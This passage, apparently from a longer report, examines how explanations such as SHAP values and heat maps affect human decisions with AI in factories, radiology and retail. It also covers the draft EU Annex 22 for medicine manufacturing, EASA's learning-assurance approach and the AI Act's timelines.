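Before the trial, the company knew only that certain processes helped the model predict yield. Suppose half the batches go through machine E and have an average yield of 86, while the rest go through machine F and average 80. SHAP might assign +3 to E and −3 to F. But the planner may send rush orders to F, and staff may hurry the cleaning of those wafers. If nobody records the cleaning, the model can only use the machine to predict the difference in yield.

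Sending all the batches through E, including the rush orders, would show which explanation is right. The average yield would rise from 83 to 86 if machine F is the cause, and stay at 83 if hurried cleaning is. The trial can distinguish the two because rush orders would no longer go through machine F, just as photographing one casting on both trays separates the effect of the tray from that of a defect.

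A trial also needs a good comparison. The 21.7% figure comes from comparing the trial with earlier production, so it could include the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a better supply of wafers. Running the old and new settings in the same weeks, with batches assigned at random, addresses this problem, but staff who know which batches are in the trial could still take extra care with them.

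The number of batches matters too. The study scales yield so that the worst batch in the records scores 0 and the best scores 100. On this scale, the average was 82.1 and the standard deviation was 12.3. If the 21.7% refers to the gap between 82.1 and 100, the gain was about 3.9 points. The average of ten batches also has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so a ten-batch trial could easily show such a gain by chance. With 40 batches, the gain would be twice the standard error.

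The improvement on a second product makes a lucky result less likely. The improvement is good evidence that the method leads to useful changes, but weaker evidence that the plant needed SHAP to find them. Senoner and colleagues argue that traditional methods can miss important causes of poor quality. A direct test would be to have experienced engineers choose two changes without the model and try those in production too.

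### A heat map for circuit-board inspectors

The engineers at Hitachi ABB could run a trial before making a permanent change based on an attribution, but an inspector has to accept or reject a part within seconds. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested whether a heat map helps inspectors make that decision at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland.

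In the 2021 experiment, each employee had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing component. The team excluded six people who ran out of time and two who approved every board, which left 48 employees with an average of nearly 14 years' experience.

All participants saw a reference picture of a good board and a model's quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map that marked where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Both groups saw the same scores, so the heat map was the only difference in the help they received.

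The table shows the average results, with the numbers of boards calculated from the published rates. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found, out of 28 | 23.0 | 26.0 | 26 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3 |
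| Correct model outputs overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | – |
| Wrong model outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Employees who saw only the score did worse than the model alone. Of those who also saw the heat map, 73.1% did better than the model. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

### Where the improvement came from

The last row of the table suggests that heat maps helped people catch the model's errors, but this result is based on few errors. The model's accuracy implies that it missed two defects and raised three false alarms across the 200 boards. On average, employees accepted 0.7 of these five errors without the heat map and 0.2 with it.

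The larger gain came from the 195 boards that the model judged correctly. Employees wrongly overruled it on about 12.7 of these without the heat map and 2.7 with it. So the heat map prevented about ten and a half mistakes per person, ten of them from under-reliance.

The evidence on over-reliance is more limited. The published rates match 15 accepted errors in 110 opportunities without the heat map and 4 in 130 with it, but all of these involve the same five boards. A factory whose model makes other kinds of error could see a different result.

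It is also unclear whether the heat map worked as an explanation. It showed people where to look, and a plain box around the suspicious area might have helped just as much. When the researchers repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory employees. If the main benefit came from comparing the model's reasoning with expert knowledge, the non-experts should probably have gained much less.

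The experiment had no group that worked without the model, so it does not show whether the score alone helped or hurt. The share of defective boards, 14%, was also higher than in normal production. Senoner and colleagues expect this had little effect on the comparison, because both groups saw the same images. But the experiment does not show how well people use heat maps when defects are rare and most flags are false alarms.

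### Radiologists who accepted more errors

The same team ran a similar experiment in 2024 with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained them. The heat map raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, but it did not help the radiologists catch the model's errors.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model outputs accepted | 72.4% | 82.1% |
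| Wrong model outputs accepted | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The radiologists agreed with the model more often when they saw a heat map, whether the model was right or wrong. By the same calculation as before, this model was also wrong about only five images, so the difference in the second row may be due to chance. If the difference is real, it may be because a missing component is obvious once someone points to it, while a faint shadow on an X-ray stays ambiguous.

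Agreeing with the model more often is still worthwhile if the model is usually right. The heat map led radiologists to accept 9.7 more of every 100 correct outputs and 6.9 more of every 100 wrong ones. If rejecting a correct output is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the heat map reduces total harm as long as the model is right more than 42% of the time.

If accepting a wrong output costs ten times as much as rejecting a correct one, the model has to be right about 88% of the time for explanations to reduce the total cost of errors. The radiologists' model was right on 45 of 50 images, or 90%, which is just above that threshold. This assumes that people would respond to a worse model's heat maps in the same way. Adding explanations to a mediocre model could therefore increase the cost of a plant's errors even though staff make fewer mistakes overall.

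### A readable rule that staff overruled

At the fashion company, staff could understand how one source of advice worked but not the other. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

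The employees received half of their recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and half from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. They accepted more of the model's recommendations and made better decisions with it. When they overruled the simple rule, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less.

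DeStefano and colleagues based their explanation on 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They call one cause "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand what it is based on. For example, if a store sold 10, 12 and 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the rule weights those weeks at 20%, 30% and 50%, it recommends about 16 bags. An employee can see that the last week raised the figure, decide that the week was a fluke and send 11. Employees can't see how the machine learning model reached its figure, so they can't dispute it in this way.

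The other cause is "social proof", the tendency to follow other people's judgement when unsure. The employees knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine learning model, which made them more willing to accept recommendations they could not question.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability. DeStefano and colleagues describe the rule and the model as performing similarly, so a difference in average accuracy probably does not explain the result, but the model also had more data. If the 20 handbags sold during a promotion that has since ended, an employee has a good reason to reduce the rule's recommendation. The employee has less reason to adjust the model's recommendation, which already takes promotions into account. Employees could therefore overrule the rule more often even if both were equally easy to understand.

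The overrides reduced sales on average, but some may still have been sensible. To measure the effect of interpretability alone, the company could show all staff the same model's recommendations but give a readable explanation to only half, as Siemens did with the heat maps. It could also compare the model with an additive one that uses the same 16 weeks of data and colleagues also helped build.

The result still matters for the argument over readable models, because Rudin compares the accuracy of models by themselves, while a company depends on the decisions people make with them. A readable model that matches an opaque one in testing can do worse in use if staff keep overriding it when it is right.

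### Explanations that people can check

At Siemens, an employee could look at the area the heat map highlighted and see whether a component was missing. At Tapestry, an employee could only judge whether a story about future demand sounded plausible, because the sales figures came later. This difference probably explains much of the conflict between the two results. An explanation can help people reject a bad output if it leads them to something they can check, but it may lead them to reject a good one if it only gives them material for an argument.

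Evidence from the retailer Zara fits this account. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers who set clearance prices with the help of software recommendations. According to a summary from IESE Business School, most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara then gave them clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, and those who had overruled the software most often began to follow it more. Managers could compare this feedback with their expectations, but it did not describe how the software worked.

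People can also have good reasons to overrule software. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, which covers a large experiment in packing orders for the Chinese company Alibaba, distinguishes two reasons workers depart from an algorithm's instructions. Some have information the algorithm lacks, while others cannot or do not want to follow an instruction exactly. An employee who knows that a promotion has ended is in the first group. Better data would make that employee's correction unnecessary, but an instruction that is hard to carry out needs to be simplified.

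Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that the online retailer Zalando made more profit on average when it blocked staff from overriding its pricing algorithm. The better the researchers had predicted an override would turn out, the less harm it did. A company could therefore block the least promising overrides and allow the rest.

An inspector's override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 200 parts. One inspector overrules it on exactly those 10 and makes no mistakes. Another overrules it on 10 parts it classified correctly and accepts all its errors, making 20 mistakes. Both have an override rate of 5%. To tell them apart, the plant has to establish the right answer for a sample of parts, including some where the inspector agreed with the model. Without this check, a plant could meet a legal duty to have a person approve every output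 even if that person's review did not improve decisions.

### Newer experiments

Direct replications of the three field studies are hard to find. The closest recent work tests explanations of model outputs in loan decisions, which resemble factory decisions only in that a person has to accept or reject the model's output.

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 179 people to judge four loan applications before and after seeing an explanation of a model's prediction. They told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation: the most important inputs, a rule, or the changes that would have reversed the prediction. Both the stated accuracy and the kind of explanation had significant effects.

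The design makes those effects hard to apply to a plant. The model was right in only two of the four cases, so anyone who believed the 96% and always followed the model was wrong half the time. The researchers also invented details such as applicants' incomes and credit scores, and generated half of the values at random, so knowledge of lending would have been less useful than with real applicants. Chae and colleagues also describe an earlier stock-trading experiment in which explanations improved decisions only when the model was highly accurate. This is consistent with the radiology result, where the heat map mainly increased agreement with a model that was usually right.

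People may also not look at an explanation at all. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School with participants acting as loan officers. They often chose not to find out why a system considered one borrower riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender had influenced the result. The Siemens employees had the heat map in front of them for every board, so a plant that shows explanations only on request should not expect the same benefit.

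Factory research has done little to fill this gap. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) reports that reviews of human-centred manufacturing find too little work on trust and autonomy, and too little testing of proposed frameworks. The Siemens experiment therefore remains unusually strong evidence, though it had only 48 participants and five model errors.

### Operators who switch a system off

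Participants in the Siemens experiment had to work through all 200 boards with the model's scores on the screen. In a plant, people may be able to stop using a model altogether. This is the most extreme form of under-reliance, because they lose all the correct outputs along with the wrong ones. Tan and Hoffmann, researchers at ABB, warn that operators will do this after the first unexplained error. They attribute the problem to industrial customers being used to equipment that behaves predictably for five to ten years or more, whereas a model's output can vary. Also, few operators or technicians know much about AI.

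The warning cannot be literally true of every plant. If a model gives 20 outputs a day and 1% are wrong, the first error comes after five days on average, and the chance of a month without one is about 1 in 400. If the warning were true everywhere, hardly any model would still be in use after its first month. Yet inspectors at Dekra have used a model on hollow axles since 2019. How operators react to an error probably depends on its consequences for them and on how useful the model had been before it.

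Tan and Hoffmann also write that industrial users, who know their machines well, are reluctant to accept opaque systems, and that explanations can make them more willing. Staff at Tapestry preferred the opaque model, which seems to contradict this. But Tan and Hoffmann describe what happens after an obvious error, and an employee sending handbags to a store may never learn which recommendations were wrong.

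A plant could test the claim on a training simulator, where a wrong output does no harm. It could insert one error into a week of otherwise correct outputs, explain the error to half the operators, and record how many in each group keep using the model.

Involving workers in a model, as well as explaining its outputs, can make them more willing to accept it. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment with a company that operates drinks vending machines. Workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but became more willing once it took their own forecasts into account. Using their forecasts may also improve the advice if the forecasts are good. But people may also accept a bad model because they or their colleagues helped to build it, so its accuracy still needs to be checked.

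### Engineers and operators in two plants

The people who build a model and those who work with it may also know the plant in different ways. For *Process industry disrupted*, Vegter, Blok and Wesselink spent two years studying how process plants introduce data-analysis tools. One researcher joined a group of engineers developing such tools. The team also interviewed staff at a chemical plant that had not yet introduced its tool and at a pharmaceutical plant that had. During the pandemic, operators showed them around by video.

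Vegter and colleagues found that engineers treat a plant as a technical system that they continually alter, while operators have a closer, almost symbiotic relationship with the process they run. They argue that developing a new tool settles who is responsible for what, that the tool may give engineers more power to redefine operators' work, and that it changes how operators perceive the process.

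The change in perception could make it harder for a plant to catch bad outputs. Suppose an operator used to notice a sticking valve from small delays in the temperature readings, but now watches only a risk score. If the score is wrong, the operator has less independent evidence for overruling it. A new operator trained on the score may never learn to notice the delays, and would not learn to do so from an explanation of the score.

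Vegter and colleagues conclude that poor results from such tools should be treated as a problem with how the tools are developed, as well as how they are used. By that standard, a company whose operators switch off a model should find out what the operators knew before sending them for more training. They may have information that the developers lacked, as the staff who topped up the train's engine oil did.

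The study covers only two companies. The researchers approached six, but managers at four declined, mostly because the work seemed too academic or offered little direct benefit. The two that took part may be more willing than most to listen to their operators. At the chemical plant, the reported effects on operators are predictions, because nobody there had yet worked with the tool.

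## Rules for drug manufacture and aviation

Most factories can decide for themselves how to test a model and how far to trust it, but drug manufacturers and aircraft makers also have to satisfy a regulator. European regulators in both industries are writing requirements for models that nobody can fully understand, and they differ on who needs an explanation.

### A draft annex for medicine factories

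Inspectors judge medicine factories in the European Union against a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Annex 22 would add requirements for AI to that guide. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, an inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S, a scheme through which medicines inspectorates around the world cooperate.

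Europe's Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, which reports that the consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. Manufacturers can prepare for the requirements, but the wording may change.

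### Which models the draft allows

Suppose a company makes a white tablet with a groove across the middle so that patients can snap it in half. Inspectors watch the tablets pass on a belt. The company wants to replace the inspectors with a camera and a neural network that estimates the probability that each tablet is defective.

PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models used in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Tablet inspection is one example, since a chipped tablet may contain too little of the drug. These models should be static, so they can't keep learning during use, and deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input.

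The draft calls a model "probabilistic" if it may give different outputs for identical inputs. The tablet network reports probabilities, but it counts as deterministic because it always reports the same probability for the same photograph. This makes test results easier to interpret, although the network will also repeat any mistake.

The case against continual learning is stronger. Suppose the network learned from inspectors' corrections, and tired inspectors on the night shift missed more cracks. The network would learn to miss them too, and the company's test results would no longer apply to it. The company can still retrain a static network on new photographs, but it then has to document the change and either retest the network or justify not doing so.

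The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models from critical applications, because it requires models used there to be static and deterministic. That reasoning doesn't cover every case, because engineers can freeze a language model and remove most of the randomness from its choice of words. A better reason for caution is that free text is much harder to score than a decision to accept or reject a tablet. The draft allows these models in non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

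### Objections to the excluded models

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked regulators to allow adaptive, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously. It also objected to the draft's division of applications into critical and non-critical, because existing international guidance sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality and the draft does not define a "direct impact".

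The missing definition would matter to the tablet company if it also used a model to choose which batches to sample more heavily. That model would not accept or reject tablets, but it would affect which defects people found. Inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether its impact was direct.

*LFF's Statement to the European Medicines Agency regarding Annex 22*, from the Finnish consortium LifeFactFuture, argues that categorical bans would disadvantage European companies against those in regions such as the United States. The statement doesn't name any useful model that the draft annex would exclude. It also asks for freedom to use AI in research and development, although the draft covers only manufacturing.

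Many others shared the general complaint. GMP Publishing describes opposition to banning specific technologies as one of the most significant themes of the consultation.

EMA has not accepted or rejected these objections. *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), EMA's page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, describes the agency as still considering the results. The agency asked experts how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and what evidence would show that guardrails (controls that prevent or catch bad outputs) work reliably. It also asked whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for generative AI regardless of guardrails and oversight.

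These questions suggest that EMA may relax the exclusions, but the workshop was not a neutral test of whether it should. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of industry associations as the presenters for all six topics on the open day. The drafting group was to review their contributions in a closed session the next day.

### Test data and the standard to beat

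Before testing, the tablet company has to describe the inputs the network will receive, including rare variations, and divide them into subgroups where relevant. It also has to set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the network replaces. The company therefore needs to measure how well its inspectors perform now, which many companies may never have done.

Suppose it gives the inspectors and the network the same 500 defective tablets.

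| | Found by inspectors | Found by network |
|---|---|---|
| Chipped tablets (400) | 360 | 392 |
| Cracked tablets (100) | 80 | 70 |
| All defective tablets (500) | 440 | 462 |

The network finds more defects than the inspectors overall but fewer cracks. The draft allows different criteria for different subgroups, but it does not specify whether the network has to match the inspectors in each one. If a crack is more dangerous than a chip, the company should require the network to match the inspectors in each subgroup, because a higher total could hide a worse result for patients.

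ISPE replied that a direct comparison may be impossible if the model changes the process around it, and proposed requiring one only where possible. That exception is reasonable for a new kind of measurement, but it would not excuse the tablet company, which can test people and the network on the same tablets.

The draft also requires the test to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" in every subgroup, but it gives no number. Under the calculation used for weld trials, the network would have to detect all 59 of 59 cracked tablets to support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Testing four kinds of defect on two production lines would require 472 defective tablets, 59 for each combination. If one tablet in 50,000 cracks, the manufacturer would have to search about three million tablets to find 59 cracked ones.

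The draft advises against generated test data, so if the company added cracks digitally, as the weld researchers did, it would need to justify this fully. It could instead crack good tablets by hand, provided the cracks look like those the tablet press causes. It should not normally test the network on a tablet also used for training, even if the photographs are different.

The network's developers should never have access to the test data, and the company has to record when and how many times it uses them. The record matters because a developer can test one version after another until one passes, a problem that also arises with welds. ISPE wanted to reduce most of the section on independent test data to its opening principle, while keeping access controls and an audit trail. This would remove the explicit duty to count the tests, and an inspector needs that count to judge how much weight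 to give a pass.

### Explanations for the people who approve the test

During testing, the system should record which features of each photograph contributed to the network's decision. The draft suggests using SHAP, heat maps or LIME, which approximates the model near a single case with a simpler, readable model. Someone has to review these features before the company approves the test results.

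The heat map for a chipped tablet might highlight the broken edge, as the reviewer would hope. But if the heat maps for several cracked tablets highlight the groove across the middle instead of the crack, the network may be classifying deep grooves as cracks. Engineers could check by testing the network on photographs of good tablets with grooves of different depths. If it rejects those with the deepest grooves, it will probably start rejecting good tablets when the company fits a new punch that makes deeper grooves.

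This is a sensible use of an explanation, but the draft relies on attributions more than the evidence supports. It does not require the company to check that a heat map is accurate or that a second method agrees with it, even though two methods disagreed in the simulated chemical plant. A reviewer could approve heat maps that all cover the defects while the network relies partly on camera noise. The review would be much more informative if the company had to alter the highlighted feature and check whether the output changes.

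ISPE proposed no changes to the explainability clauses, and none of the six workshop topics was specifically about them. The requirement may therefore receive little scrutiny before it reaches the final text, even though it is one of the draft's weaker parts.

### What happens to an undecided tablet

Under the draft, companies should log the network's confidence in each test result and set a suitable threshold for making decisions. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the network label the result "undecided". The company decides what happens next.

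Suppose the network accepts tablets with less than a 2% probability of being defective, rejects those above 90%, and labels the rest undecided. A tablet with a faint line beside its groove gets 40%, so the machine drops it into a separate tray for an inspector to examine under a magnifying lens. The inspector returns the tablet to the batch if the line is dust and rejects it if the line is a crack.

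This can make up for a network's weakness on one kind of defect. Suppose the network rejects 70 of the 100 cracked tablets in the test, labels 25 undecided and accepts 5. If inspectors find 80% of the cracks in the undecided tablets, the whole process catches 90, compared with 80 for inspectors alone. The undecided tablets are probably harder to inspect than average, but even if inspectors find only half of those cracks, the process catches 82 or 83.

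The company could also use the label to make the network look better than it is. If it leaves the undecided tablets out of the calculation, the network finds 70 of 75 cracks, or 93%. The data scientist who deleted the most difficult loan applicants improved his accuracy in a similar way. The company should report the share of undecided tablets and the result of the whole process, including the inspectors.

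Inspecting every undecided tablet may not be worth the time. In a batch of 200,000, an undecided rate of 0.5% gives 1,000 tablets, which take nearly three hours to inspect at ten seconds each. If a tablet costs 0.05 to make, throwing them away costs only 50. If it is a cancer drug that costs 50 a tablet, throwing them away costs 50,000, and inspection is clearly worthwhile. In either case, the company should record the number of undecided tablets, because a sudden rise could mean that a lamp is failing or that the tablets have changed.

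The threshold is useful only if the confidence scores are reliable. A tablet of the wrong medicine might look unlike anything in the training data and still get a 1% probability of being defective, so it would never reach the tray. The draft does not explicitly require calibration. ISPE mentions the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with 1 for a defect and 0 for a good tablet. For a probability of 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the tablet is defective and 0.81 if it is good. ISPE raised the score when arguing for more advanced models, but it would be useful for the tablet network too.

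### When a person checks every output

The draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. The company must then describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk and how much the model has been tested, the person may have to review every output.

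In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case in which such reviews failed. A drug company used an AI tool to classify the risk of deviations, which are departures from its normal procedures. The quality team approved each classification, and each looked plausible. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site had only medium and low ratings, though some of its deviations should have been rated high risk. The tool was trained on data from a factory making sterile products, while this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and gave low or medium ratings when they were absent.

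This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it shows why reviewing every output may be a poor substitute for testing the model. ISPE's objection to such review was instead that it could discourage companies from using machine learning. ISPE preferred automated monitoring that alerts experts when something looks abnormal. Monitoring might have caught the fault sooner, but only if somebody had thought to compare the sites.

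Other parts of the draft would have helped more. Under the draft, companies should monitor whether inputs stay within the range they tested the model on, which the packaging site's reports did not cover. Companies must also assess any change to the model, the process or the physical objects used as inputs. For example, the tablet company would have to consider retesting the model after fitting a new punch.

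### Learning assurance in aviation

Aircraft software engineers normally trace code back to written requirements, but they cannot trace the weights of a trained network this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes an alternative called learning assurance in its concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). The developer has to show, through planned and systematic work, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data.

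For an invented camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the work could go as follows.

1. Define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the model has to work. These might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres and paved runways.
2. Collect data that cover those conditions, and keep the training, validation and test data separate.
3. Train the model, then check that it works on new images and that small changes to an image do not upset it.
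4. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because rounding the weights to save memory can change its outputs.
5. Check the finished system against the original requirements.

Much of this resembles Annex 22. The operational design domain serves the same purpose as the description of the tablet network's inputs, and EASA's paper also covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The draft annex has no separate step for converting the model, but its rules on changes would apply if the company converted the network after testing it.

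EASA is clearer about who needs an explanation. Developers, certification staff and accident investigators need to know how the model behaves and why it gave a particular output. For the runway camera, this could mean recording the images and the model's outputs so investigators can replay a landing. They may have weeks to study the recordings and can try several attribution methods.

EASA wants the explanations that pilots and air traffic controllers get while working to be understandable, relevant and available at the right time. A pilot might spend ten seconds reading a ranked list of image features, and an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second covers 700 metres in that time. The message "Runway not confirmed: glare" would be more useful, because the pilot would know to stop relying on the camera.

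The explainability clauses in the draft Annex 22 apply to testing, so the inspector examining an undecided tablet need not be shown a heat map. This may be a missed opportunity, since heat maps helped the Siemens employees judge circuit boards. An aircraft on approach cannot be set aside for later inspection as a tablet can, so the runway system needs a safe response to uncertainty before the flight begins, such as a rule that the crew abandon the landing if they cannot see the runway themselves.

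EASA also accepts that developers may never understand a model well enough. In that case, they can reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the model's outputs and switching to a conventional backup system when necessary. This is more realistic than requiring an explanation that may be wrong, provided the backup does not fail under the same conditions as the model.

In November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal includes "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods that EASA already accepts. A company can propose another method if it shows that the method meets the requirement. ISPE wanted similar freedom in Annex 22, which it criticised for prescribing methods as well as results.

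### When the AI Act applies to safety components

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in many industries. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and provide instructions that cover accuracy and limitations. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, ignore or override their output, and stop them. The Act explicitly states that the people overseeing a system should be able to recognise automation bias.

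Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies, are also high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to infrastructure in August 2026 and to products in August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed both dates. The table shows the new dates, taken from IntuitionLabs, alongside invented examples.

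| System | Example | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure | A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product under the listed laws | A model that opens a relief valve on a boiler | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of an aircraft | The runway camera | Through aviation rules, which have to take the Act's requirements into account |
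| Quality inspection | The tablet network | Probably never, because it protects patients from bad tablets and is not a safety component of a listed product |

Some companies may find it hard to tell which row of the table applies to them. In a mid-2025 questionnaire, which AFME (2025) published, the Commission asked for views on what counts as a safety component and for practical examples.

The Act's other transparency duties started earlier. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on generative AI, which include labelling deepfakes and some generated text. These duties do not require the maker of the boiler model to explain its outputs.

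The new duties generally do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date, unless its design later changes significantly. A boiler maker could therefore sell a model in July 2028 and leave it unchanged for years without meeting those duties.
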